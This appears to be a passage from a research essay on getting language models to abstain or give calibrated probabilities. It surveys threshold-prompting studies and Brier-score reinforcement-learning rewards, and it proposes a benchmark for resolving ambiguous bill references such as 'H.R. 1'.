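Telling a model to answer only when it is more than 90% sure may not make it apply that threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of small open models, using general-knowledge questions, and found that the wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

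The models barely used the threshold even when the prompt stated how likely their answer was to be right. Larger models do somewhat better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B gave its own confidence only about two thirds as much weight as the threshold. Moon also describes a test in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

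A more reliable design has the model supply a probability and a separate program apply the threshold. When Moon did this, after adjusting the probabilities on questions with known answers, the models answered less often and more accurately as the threshold rose:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

The adjustment did not always carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another with a 75% threshold, the models scored worse than if they had declined every question. An adjustment fitted on famous bills could fail on obscure ones in the same way.

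### A test that adds context step by step

Researchers could test the whole process by extending the test proposed earlier for bare bill numbers. They would start with real passages that clearly identify one document, such as dated news reports about a bill, remove all the clues, then restore them one at a time:

| What the model sees | Example | Suitable reply at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | "What would H.R. 1 do?" | List the bills or ask, unless one is above 90% |
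| Number and subject | "What would H.R. 1, the tax bill, do?" | List the tax bills or ask, unless one is above 90% |
| Number, subject and date | "A newspaper from December 2017 mentions H.R. 1, the tax bill. What would it do?" | Answer and name the Congress |
| Number and Congress | "What would H.R. 1 of the 115th Congress do?" | Answer without a question |
| Right bill missing from the list | "What would H.R. 1, the family leave bill, do?", with a list that starts in 2009 | Choose "none of these" and search earlier years |

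The same steps would work for case names, short titles and sections of the US Code. The clue to restore would be the court, jurisdiction or tax year.

Unlike most benchmarks, this test would hide the intended document from the model. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out such cases, citing a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They suggest extending the definition to include hidden context, which here would be the bill that the original passage was about.

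A simulated user could answer the model's questions, as in the study by Dutta and colleagues, where the user revealed only facts prepared in advance. Some of the simulated users should not know the Congress, like a real person with an undated article. The test would have four main scores:

- Choice of referent: how often the model is right when it commits to a document.
- Calibration: the Brier score and calibration error at each step, so that easy references don't hide poor results on hard ones.
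- Needless questions: how often the model asks when the context already identifies the document.
- Silent errors: how often it answers about the wrong document without naming it or mentioning the alternatives.

A model could avoid silent errors by always asking, or needless questions by never asking, so neither score means much alone. One total could combine them with the other mistakes:

Cost = *k* × silent errors + *j* × wrong answers that name their assumption + questions

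Here *j* is the average harm from a wrong answer when the reader has a chance to catch it. Researchers would have to measure it by giving such answers to real readers. They could estimate *k* by timing how long lawyers take to answer a question and how long they take to discover and correct a citation to the wrong document, though this would miss the harm from mistakes that nobody discovers.

The researchers should report the total for several values of *k* and tell the model which value applies. A model that follows the rule would ask more often as *k* rises, and if it asks about a reference at one value of *k*, it would also ask at every higher value. To measure a silent error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 460 references at each step.

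### Training models to give honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for each. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, as it does on benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

Reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

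As before, *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the most probable answer and stating its true probability. For a candidate with a 50% chance of being right, stating 50% gives an expected reward of 0.25, while stating 95% gives about 0.05.

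Other scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.19, but an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that came with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

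| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error on similar questions | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with little loss of accuracy. An error of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large, so a model trained this way on general questions would probably need further training on legal references.

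*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to lists of candidates, which is closer to what resolving "H.R. 1" requires. Their model lists three answers and a probability for each. On medical cases that can have several correct diagnoses, its probabilities were well calibrated, with an error of 0.01 for the top answer. But its top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained the same way to give only one answer.

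The method worked less well on questions with one right answer and missing information. The three probabilities tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The calibration error for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. A reference to a bill also has one intended referent, so this is the more relevant result. Requiring a "none of these" entry might help, because the probabilities should then add up to 100%, but Puri and colleagues did not test this.

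Decision models don't have to generate a list of options, because the user supplies it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that training them with a reward based on the Brier score encourages calibrated probabilities, while rewarding only correct choices is likely to make them overconfident. Small models can also learn from a decision model's probabilities. Demir trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate Jev, and its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025 after about 90 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

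Training a model to apply the threshold itself has been less successful. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer more than 90% of the questions at a threshold of 75%.

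None of these studies trained a model to choose among bills with the same number. Developers could create training examples by deleting the Congress from passages that name it, which leaves an ambiguous reference with a known answer. But writers may be more likely to name the Congress when they mean an old bill, so a model trained on such passages could underestimate how often a bare "H.R. 1" means the current one.
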